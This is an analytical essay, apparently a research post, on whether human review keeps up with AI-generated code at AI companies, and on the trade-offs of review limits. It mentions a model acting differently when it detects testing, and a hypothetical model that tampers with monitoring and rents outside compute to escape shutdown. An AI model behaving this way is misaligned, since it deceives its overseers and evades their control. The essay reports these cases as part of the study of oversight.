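| Detected AI use | None detected | 71% | None detected | 1.4 |
| From high-volume accounts | 49% | 20% | 1.8 | 0.8 |

Judging by the first row, people kept reviewing most ordinary changes. Across all three groups, though, they reviewed about 76% of merged changes in early 2024 and about 68% in June 2026. Coverage fell because the high-volume accounts' share of merged changes grew from 5% to 15%. Changes merged without another person's review rose from about 4,000 a month to about 16,000, although some of that growth comes from projects that weren't active in 2024.

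The drop for high-volume accounts depends heavily on which projects we count. In the 332 repositories active in every quarter, people reviewed 44% of these accounts' changes in June 2026, compared with 44% to 55% in early 2024. Most of the fall to 20% therefore comes from projects that became active later and may never have reviewed such changes much. Bodkin and colleagues also defined the group by volume alone and did not look at what the changes contained, so many could be routine updates that nobody needs to read closely.

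People reviewed AI-written changes less often than other changes when we weighted each repository by its number of changes. When we weighted by number of contributors instead, both rates were about 78%. The gap must come largely from projects where a few people merge a great many AI-written changes, and there is little sign that reviewers in general let AI code through unchecked.

The comparison can't settle that, however, because the group with no detected AI use certainly contains AI-written code. Bodkin and colleagues identified AI use mostly from traces left by coding tools, and some popular tools leave none. Regular contributors with no detected AI use submitted 2.3 times as much code as in 2024, which would be surprising if none of them used AI.

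The comments changed more than the coverage did. Among ordinary changes, comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of the early-2024 rate for work without detected AI use and to 36% for work with it. This measure falls when reviewers write fewer comments, but it also falls when each change gets longer. The published counts are detailed enough to separate the two:

| Reviewed changes | Average length in lines | Average comments per change |
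|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | 370 | 1.45 |
| June 2026, no detected AI use | 600 | 1.10 |
| June 2026, detected AI use | 770 | 1.11 |

Reviewers made about a quarter fewer comments on changes that were between 65% and 110% longer, so most of the fall in comments per line comes from the extra length. If the extra lines are new logic, reviewers are examining each piece about half as closely as before. If they are mostly generated files, which the line counts include, reviewers' attention may have dropped by a quarter or less.

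Comments are also a rough measure of attention. A reviewer who understands a change and finds nothing wrong may write nothing, and even in this period about three-quarters of ordinary changes had no inline comment from a person. AI reviewers may now make the small remarks that people used to make. Bodkin and colleagues call the decline only "suggestive" of reduced attention, which seems right. Still, they cite a 2014 study by McIntosh and others in which participation in review predicted how many defects appeared after release, so it would be rash to assume that thinner review is harmless.

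### What flat merge and revert rates can show

In a July 2026 study of 802 developers, He and colleagues measured 2.09 times as many pull requests but found neither delay nor obvious damage. The share that merged stayed flat, as did the share later reverted, or undone.

This result is evidence against the gloomiest predictions. If AI tools had been filling these projects with code that visibly breaks, teams would have rejected more of it at review or reverted more of it afterwards. It also fits the open-source data for regular contributors, whose submitted and merged code grew at about the same rate.

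The flat merge rate is weaker evidence that review kept its quality. If the reviewers' total hours stayed the same, each change got on average 48% as much time as before. The reviewers may have worked longer, used AI to read faster, or read less, and a flat merge rate is compatible with any of these. A team that approves nearly everything by habit will also have a steady merge rate.

A change is reverted only if someone notices a problem, traces it to that change, and decides to undo it instead of writing a fix on top. Nobody would have reverted the filter that removed deceptive conversations only in English until somebody tested the model in French. If people read less of the code after it merges, they will notice fewer faults, so the revert rate can fall while the code gets worse.

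Delay in finding faults causes a similar problem. Suppose 4% of changes contain a serious fault, and a fault takes 26 weeks on average to come to light. With a constant chance of discovery each week, about 26% of the faults surface within eight weeks, so a study that stops at eight weeks measures a fault rate of 1.06%. Now suppose AI raises the share of faulty changes to 6%, but the faults are now subtler and take 40 weeks on average to come to light. Only 18% surface within eight weeks, so the study measures a fault rate of 1.09%. The measured rate has barely changed, although the true rate has risen by half.

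Even if the share of bad changes really does stay flat, a project that produces 2.09 times as many changes ends up with 2.09 times as many bad ones. For an ordinary program, twice the features may be worth the extra faults. The faults matter more for an AI company, since every faulty change that touches training data is a separate chance to damage a model.

### What happened inside the AI companies

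Measurements of public code may not apply to frontier companies, which keep most of their code private. Bodkin and colleagues note that no frontier lab has published metrics showing whether people understand what the agents produce. The remaining evidence is staff remarks and the companies' output totals.

Bodkin and colleagues quote OpenAI staff who say openly that code goes unread. One of them, Daniel Selsam, barely looks at code now, and he wrote that researchers and engineers increasingly depend on the models "even to perceive the world." If so, the summaries and charts that people rely on instead of the code also come from a model.

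Boris Cherny similarly placed Anthropic at a stage of AI adoption where agents carry out development and people step in only for exceptions. The safeguards at that stage are automatic reviews and control over what information the agents receive. Engineers who still read every line have less reason to post about it, so these remarks may overstate how common unread code is.

Anthropic's output figures are harder to dismiss. Code merged per engineer stayed roughly constant from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it, and climbed faster in 2026 as models worked for longer on their own. The eightfold rise since 2024 counts merged lines, which have already passed whatever review the company requires, so most of this work can't still be waiting for review.

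Anthropic says its engineers now direct and review work instead of typing code, so they presumably have more time to read it. But with eight times as much code, an engineer who went from one hour of reading a day to three would still give each line only three-eighths of the time it got before. Some of the new code may be simple enough to need less reading, and Claude's automated reviewer covers part of the rest. Still, unless Anthropic's engineers read very little in 2024, they almost certainly read each line less closely now.

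### What METR found at Anthropic

A company could merge eight times as much code without its models improving any faster. METR's assessment is the best available evidence that Anthropic's models are improving faster. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free.

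METR relied partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. METR's central estimate is that scores on the index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices of analysis gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR said this lower figure could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

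METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that AI mostly assists Anthropic's researchers and has made few fully autonomous contributions so far. This matters for review because a researcher who works alongside an agent all day sees more of what it does than one who receives a finished result.

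If careful human review had set the pace throughout, progress could have doubled only if review capacity had doubled too. Anthropic may have added reviewers or let Claude do part of the reviewing. People may have read less of the work, or something other than review may have set the pace all along. METR's headline number is equally consistent with each of these explanations. It also can't be used to tell whether unread work has done any damage, because the index measures tasks that are easy to verify, and a model can improve quickly on those while having a fault that no benchmark tests.

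In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff estimated that the newest internal model made them around 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. They had reported half that gain a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because a gain for one person is not a gain for the company. If the 12 is accurate and the overall pace has doubled, Amdahl's law implies that about 45% of the original process has not sped up at all, which could be review, waiting for experiments or meetings.

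Infobae reports that METR saw no evidence of major constraints in algorithms, computing or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. METR said it was not confident in this conclusion and that its understanding of the constraints had changed several times during the assessment.

A finding that nothing will stop progress doesn't rule out that review sets its pace. Anthropic could be improving its models twice as fast as before and still be limited by how quickly people can review the work. Human review is not among the three constraints that Infobae lists.

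According to thezvi, Anthropic's redactions included the analysis of the various bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check how METR reached this view. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's are uncertain how to read it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat reproduced. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing exactly what drives the speedup would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. That argument is reasonable for training methods but much less convincing for statistics on how long changes wait for approval, which would help a rival very little.

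### Whether computing sets the pace instead

People who doubt that review has much effect on the speed of research often point to a shortage of chips. Agents can propose experiments using little computing, but running a large one can occupy thousands of processors for days. Chan and colleagues mention a shortage of computing among the things that could dampen any acceleration from AI research. The backlog of untested hypotheses in the Google survey fits this explanation as well as it fits a shortage of people.

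Suppose agents propose 800 experiments a week, the company's chips can run 100, and its reviewers can read 150 results. Limiting experiments to the number reviewers can check would not slow the work. Now suppose the agents find a way to run each experiment with a third of the computing. The chips could run 300 experiments, but the reviewers could still read only 150 results, so review capacity would set the pace if every result had to be reviewed. Much of what agents do well is this kind of efficiency work, so a shortage of chips may protect careful review only for a while.

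METR found that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, which counts against the simplest version of the computing explanation. If computing had been a hard limit, progress could not have doubled while computing grew at its usual rate. Anthropic must be getting more out of its chips, which suggests that ideas and engineering limited its progress at least as much as computing did. But the finding covers only training compute, and a company might still be short of chips for small experiments.

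The two limits may also apply to different kinds of work. Writing a code change takes little computing, so a shortage of chips doesn't limit the number of pull requests, and we would expect the number of comments per line to fall, as it has. A new training method needs large runs to test it, and the few results from those runs probably get plenty of attention. If that is right, review is thinnest on the everyday code that surrounds a training run, including its data filters, and a company could be short of both chips and careful reviewers at the same time.

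### Measurements that would decide it

A company could find out which of these explanations applies to it, mostly from records it already has or could easily start to keep. Chan and colleagues, who proposed a set of metrics in March 2026, distinguish the ability to oversee AI research from the oversight that takes place. A company with plenty of qualified staff can still skip reading the work to save time or money. Chan and colleagues define the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight the work needs and the oversight it gets.

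Several of their metrics are relevant to the question. Automated time-tracking would show how many hours researchers spend on review, and figures on how a company divides its computing would show how much goes to experiments. In a retrospective, the company would check AI-produced code and analyses for defects and trace each defect back to the level of oversight the work received. Bodkin and colleagues add that these retrospectives would record how long it took to find each defect. Together with the time that changes spend waiting for approval, which any code-hosting service can supply, these measurements would distinguish between the explanations.

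| Measurement as agents' output grows | If work waits for reviewers | If reviewers read less | If computing sets the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days a finished change waits for approval | Rising | Steady | Steady |
| Reviewer minutes per 100 lines | Steady | Falling | Steady |
| Time an experiment queues for chips | Short | Short | Long |
| Serious faults per 1,000 merged changes, counted a year later | Steady | Rising | Steady |

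A team could show more than one pattern at once, and the fourth row assumes that reading catches faults. If review minutes per line fell and the fault count was still steady after a year, that would be the best evidence yet that much careful reading is unnecessary or that AI reviewers have replaced it.

The retrospectives would need careful interpretation, because companies review risky work more thoroughly. For example, a company might have 200 risky changes, of which 10% contain a fault, and 800 routine ones, of which 1% do. If reviewers spent an hour on each risky change and caught half of the faults, but barely looked at the routine ones, 5% of the risky changes would still be faulty, compared with 1% of the routine ones. Someone who compared only these rates would wrongly conclude that careful review makes faults five times as likely.

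A company can avoid this by randomly choosing, within each kind of change, which ones get a full reading and which a quick one. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a drop in serious faults from 1% to 0.5%, it would need about 4,700 changes in each group. A large AI company probably merges that many within weeks, but it would then have to wait for the faults to surface, which is the method's main weakness. Bodkin and colleagues object that retrospectives are lagging indicators, and that Chan and colleagues name no level at which automation has gone too far. By the time a year's faults have surfaced, the company may have trained several models using the code.

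Chan and colleagues rate the retrospectives as the most laborious of their oversight metrics, because a company must first tag every output with the review it received. Time-tracking is easier to start but raises privacy problems, since it records individual researchers' activities throughout the day. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could share some of the sensitive figures with governments in confidence, perhaps as industry-wide totals. Companies could report waiting times and reading times without any of these measures. If Anthropic or OpenAI published them for the past two years, the figures would show whether the growth in merged code came from more hours of reading or from less reading per line.

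## What a slower pace would gain and cost

If reviewers now read less so that research can keep its pace, a company that adopted a review limit would slow down. The delay would be worthwhile only if people used it to find faults and learn things they now miss, and if that outweighed the harm of delaying the benefits of research. Amodei wrote in September that proposals to slow AI made little sense in 2023 because nobody had a good answer for what they would do with the extra time. He compared studying the models of that time for alignment risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn much more from today's models, so an extra year or two would now be useful if companies spent it on alignment.

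### What people could do with the time

Delaying the use of a new dataset helps only if someone reads it during the delay and would recognise a fault. Suppose ten experiments a week use the dataset. If a reviewer finds a fault before the experiments start, the team corrects one file. If someone finds it eight weeks after they start, the team has 80 experiments to check and perhaps a model to retrain. If the team delays the experiments for eight weeks but nobody reads the dataset, the same 80 experiments use the faulty data two months later.

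Anthropic used its latest delay, which held back the pretraining of its next model, to move staff to security and monitoring and to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving*. The figure comes from the company and does not measure how serious the issues were. Anthropic could have moved some of those people without the delay, so the delay may explain only part of the result.

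A pause between models gives researchers time to study one before it helps build the next, provided their methods can reveal its faults in that time. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei hopes the time would improve the companies' operations, alignment, testing, and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). Much of that work takes longer than the 14 days Anthropic has promised to wait. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the promise to slowing a car from 90 to 85 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude would follow once self-improvement takes off. Six 14-day waits would total 12 weeks, far short of Amodei's year or two.

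The timing of the delay also matters. AI Futures Project argues that extra time is most valuable late in the automation of AI research, when moving fast is more dangerous and safety work can draw on more capable models. It criticises fixed limits on research computing because most of the delay they cause comes early. A review limit might do better, since it slows research more as agents produce more. But the pressure to stop reviewing the agents' work would also be greatest in the late stages.

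Finally, people could use the time to keep understanding the systems they are responsible for. If a company has to stop its agents after an incident, as OpenAI did with its most capable models in September, staff who know the code can look for the cause themselves, while staff who approved it unread would need help from the agents they have just switched off. This only works if a company keeps the same people on one part of the system long enough to learn it. If it met its limit by hiring a hundred contractors to read unconnected changes, they would catch some bugs, but nobody would understand the whole system.

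### The argument for speed

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) argues against a long delay because of what people alive today would lose by waiting. About 170,000 people die every day, and he expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to cure diseases and reverse ageing. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who may die in surgery but will certainly die without it, whereas critics often compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette.

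In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live. If superintelligence goes well, they keep the low death rate of healthy 20-year-olds and can expect about 1,400 years. If there is a chance *x* that it kills everyone at once, launching it raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97%. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would be 33%.

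Bostrom's argument leaves room for delaying launch, because safety work can lower the risk in the meantime. He assumes that each person's yearly chance of dying stays constant during the wait. If that chance is 1 in 40, to match the 40 years, and the risk of catastrophe is 10%, waiting a year takes about 31 expected years of life from each person (0.025 × 0.9 × 1,400) and adds one. The wait is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk by at least 2.2 percentage points, to 7.8% or less.

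However, the simple model's death rate of 1 in 40 would mean about 200 million deaths a year, while the actual number is about 62 million, or 170,000 a day. Most people alive today will not die for decades, so the model overstates the harm of a short delay. With the actual death rate, a one-year delay needs to cut the risk by only about 0.6 percentage points to be worthwhile.

For most of the cases Bostrom considers, the best delay is a few years at most. It is longest when safety improves at a moderate rate, because very fast improvement soon makes further waiting unnecessary and very slow improvement means waiting gains little. A review limit would resemble the slow case if work sat in a queue and reviewers learned nothing from it. Bostrom often favours moving quickly to very capable AI and then pausing briefly before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth," and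 he warns that a badly made pause could do more harm than good. He and AI Futures Project disagree about how much delay is worthwhile, but both would put it late in development, whereas a review limit would spread some of it throughout.

His calculation includes only people who are already alive. He leaves future generations for later work, and accepts that the risk of extinction becomes a central concern when they count. The model also adds up years of life without regard to who gets them. Few people would accept the implication that it would be right to kill 97% of people so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years, which averages 42 years across the whole population. Häggström, who is 58, is one of the people the argument is meant to benefit, but he objects because he thinks the race to superintelligence threatens his chances of reaching 65.

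Amodei wants to slow down but shares some of this urgency. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. This is one reason he calls a full pause undesirable. His other reasons are that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and that he thinks companies can build it safely. Thezvi complains that Amodei doesn't explain this last belief or say whether he would want a pause if every country joined it.

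### How much later the cures would come

Slower AI research may delay medicine by less than it delays AI. Blekhman points out in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* that a research grant takes 12 to 18 months to win, that recruiting patients for a clinical study takes years, and that some experiments have to wait for mice to grow old. If reading papers and forming hypotheses take 5% of a project's time, AI that does them 100 times faster shortens the project by less than 5%. Getting that AI a year late would therefore delay a ten-year project by six months at most.

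This applies to AI that saves researchers time, but a model might also suggest a treatment that nobody would otherwise have tried. If that model arrived a year late, the treatment could come nearly a year late too. Robin, an AI system from the nonprofit FutureHouse, has identified a candidate treatment for dry macular degeneration, a leading cause of blindness. A review limit delays medical progress more if future models mainly contribute ideas than if they mainly save time.

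Medicine can also benefit from existing models while research on new ones slows. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, suggests moving staff and computing from the most dangerous research to safety work, scientific tools such as the protein-structure program AlphaFold, and wider use of existing AI, but only after automated research crosses a danger threshold set in advance. The AI Futures Project would require companies to spend perhaps 70% of their computing on serving customers. These measures would reduce the harm that delay does to patients, but they don't address Bostrom's argument, because his 1,400 years depend on AI that doesn't exist yet.

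### Security fixes and the reviewers' own work

A review limit can make a company less safe if it delays security fixes. Suppose Anthropic's 18,000 security issues each needed a fix that took 15 minutes to review. That is 4,500 hours of reading, or more than 22 weeks for 20 reviewers who each have 10 hours a week for review and spend all of it on these fixes. Attackers could exploit the vulnerabilities in the meantime. A sensible rule would let a company apply small, easily reversed security fixes at once and review them afterwards. Some engineers would be tempted to label other changes as security fixes, so auditors would need to check a sample.

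Reviewing also takes people away from their own work. A company with 40 alignment researchers would lose the equivalent of ten if each spent a quarter of their time reading agents' results. Productive agents might more than make up for this, but the few people qualified to judge the work are often the ones best able to do it. Carlsmith thinks it looks like "a recipe for disaster" if AI speeds up capabilities research while safety work still depends on slow, scarce humans, unless little safety work turns out to be needed or companies hold back.

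### One rule for two kinds of research

Lermen argues that automation will speed up capability research much more than alignment research, because capability is easier to score. In 2024 the best models solved about 20% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real software bugs, and by early 2026 several solved more than 85%. An agent can work towards raising a score like that, but it is much harder to score whether a model deceives people, seeks power or accepts correction. Some alignment questions are conceptual, such as what a model should do when two people with authority over it give conflicting instructions.

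Even when alignment research has a test, the score can mislead. According to Lermen's summary of Anthropic's results, Claude Mythos Preview mentioned in about 1% of transcripts that it might be in a test, but probes of its internal activity found signs of this awareness in 29%. When researchers suppressed the internal signal, the model misbehaved somewhat more. A reviewer who sees good behaviour in a test therefore can't tell from the transcripts whether the model would behave the same way elsewhere.

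Alignment research is harder to evaluate than capabilities research, but the difference is one of degree. Interpretability has some benchmarks, and Anthropic's automated researchers improved measured scores for ten alignment failures. Capability scores can also mislead, as when Codex's large advantage in tuning disappeared on held-out data. Carlsmith takes some comfort that the difficulty of evaluating research also slows capabilities work, which gives companies a commercial reason to solve the problem. But the solutions may come too late for alignment.

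Suppose a company has 20 reviewers who each review for 10 hours a week. Half of them review capability results, which take 1 hour each because the reviewer mostly has to confirm a score. The other half review alignment results, which take 5 hours each. Together they review 100 capability results and 20 alignment results a week. If agents produce 100 of each per week, a review limit doesn't slow capability research but cuts alignment research to a fifth of its speed. If agents produce 200 of each, capability research runs at half speed and alignment research at a tenth.

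This objection to a single rule is weaker than it looks, because it counts an unread alignment result as equal to a checked one. Without a limit, the reviewers would still read only 20 alignment results a week, and the company would accept the other 180 unread. The limit removes only those 180, so the loss depends on how useful they are. An unread tool for inspecting models may be very useful, since its users will notice if it doesn't work. An unread argument that a model is safe has little value and can do harm if people act on it.

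### Ways to protect alignment research

A company could reserve a share of the reviewers' hours for alignment work, review alignment work more lightly, or limit only capability work. The table continues the example with 200 alignment results and 200 capability results a week. The assumptions are that 10% of alignment results contain a serious fault, and that a five-hour review catches three-quarters of these faults and a one-hour review catches a quarter.

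| Rule | Capability results reviewed per week | Alignment results accepted per week | Serious faults among the accepted alignment results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same limit, hours split equally | 100 | 18.5 | 0.5 |
| Separate budgets, with five-sixths of the hours for alignment | 33 | 31 | 0.8 |
| One-hour reviews for alignment | 100 | 97.5 | 7.5 |
| Limit on capability work only | 100 | 198.5 | 18.5 |

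Separate budgets keep alignment and capability research level with each other. Serious faults among the accepted alignment results rise from 0.5 to 0.8 a week, but only because the company accepts more results, and the faulty share stays at about 2.7%. But separate budgets also cut capability research to a sixth of what the agents produce, which few companies would accept voluntarily. People who can confirm a benchmark score may not be able to judge an alignment result, so the company would have to train or hire reviewers.

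With one-hour reviews, the company accepts about five times as many alignment results and 15 times as many serious faults. Carlsmith describes another arrangement, in which automated alignment research continues while people evaluate it and step in only if they find a problem. This avoids delays, but other work may build on a fault before the reviewers reach it.

A limit on capability work alone would leave alignment research running at full speed, and in the example nobody reads nine-tenths of that research. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* proposes an even narrower limit, covering only training that uses a lot of computing and aims to automate AI research or chip design, or to produce other potentially catastrophic technologies such as engineered pathogens.

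These exemptions all depend on who decides which work qualifies, and under Anthropic's 14-day rule the company itself decides. AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capabilities, and doubts that a regulator could separate the two when the company knows far more about the work.

It therefore proposes to use publication instead of classification. Companies would have to spend a minimum share of their computing on safety research, perhaps starting at 5% and rising to 25%, and publish the results and most of the code. Auditors would decide what a company could keep secret. A company that used this computing for capability research would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its rivals. However, companies would keep their best code out of the experiments, which could make the safety work less relevant to their newest models. A review limit could use the same test and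 let alignment work skip the queue if the company published it. Outside researchers could then look for faults as well.

Publication reduces the incentive to mislabel work, but a wrong safety result can still do harm, because a company that trusts it may let a dangerous model help build its successors. Lermen imagines a model that tampers with the monitoring, so that its developers underestimate how fast capability is rising and overestimate how fast alignment is improving. The model then rents computers elsewhere, so shutting down one data centre no longer stops it. No system has done all of this, although some of the early steps have appeared separately in existing systems.

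A false alarm, by contrast, usually only wastes time. It therefore makes more sense to base the depth of review on how people will use a result than on whether it is labeled "safety". Warnings and research tools can have a light review, while a claim that a model is safe should get the full five hours. If five of the 200 weekly alignment results were claims of this kind, they would take 25 of the 100 hours set aside for alignment, leaving enough time to review 75 of the other 195 results for an hour each. Even careful reading may not be enough for claims that a model is safe, because researchers at the UK AI Security Institute expect reviewers to misjudge how pieces of safety evidence fit together.

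### From answers to policies

The right policy depends on whether human reviewers catch the faults that matter when they have enough time, whether AI reviewers can replace most of the reading humans do, whether rivals will hold back (by choice or by law), and whether the extra time is worth the benefits it delays. The table covers every combination of yes and no answers to these four questions.

| Does human review catch what matters? | Can AI reviewers be trusted? | Will rivals hold back? | Is the extra time worth its cost? | Policy |
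|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Strict limit on all accepted work |
| Yes | No | No | Yes | Limit on the riskiest work |
| Yes | Yes | Either | Yes | Sampled audits of what AI reviewers approve |
| Yes | No | Either | No | Sampled audits, with no waiting |
| Yes | Yes | Either | No | No limit |
| No | Either | Either | Either | No review limit |

If rivals won't hold back, a strict limit uses up a company's lead, so it makes sense to reserve the limit for work where a mistake would do the most damage. Sampled audits suit people who trust AI reviewers but want to know if the reviewers get worse. They also suit people who don't trust AI reviewers but think waiting would sacrifice too much, since a few audits can show that something is badly wrong without holding up everything else. If human review misses what matters, a review limit only adds delay, and anyone who still wants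 more time would do better with a waiting period or a limit on computing.

Sceptics of rapid self-improvement tend to end up near the bottom of the table. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, says in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* that he sees little cause for concern and no chance of a slowdown. Anyone who agrees with him on both points has reason to support sampled audits at most. Bostrom's readers could answer the last question either way, depending on how large they think the risk is and how much a year of review would reduce it.

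The case for waiting can also differ within one company. If a change is meant to make training faster, timing a run and having an AI review the change may be enough, and waiting for a person gains little. But few people today would trust an AI reviewer alone to check a claim that a new model isn't deceiving its developers, and the effects of a mistake could be permanent. That claim should wait for human review even if rivals don't. If people can't judge it reliably either, the company shouldn't treat their approval as evidence that the model is safe to use in developing its successor.
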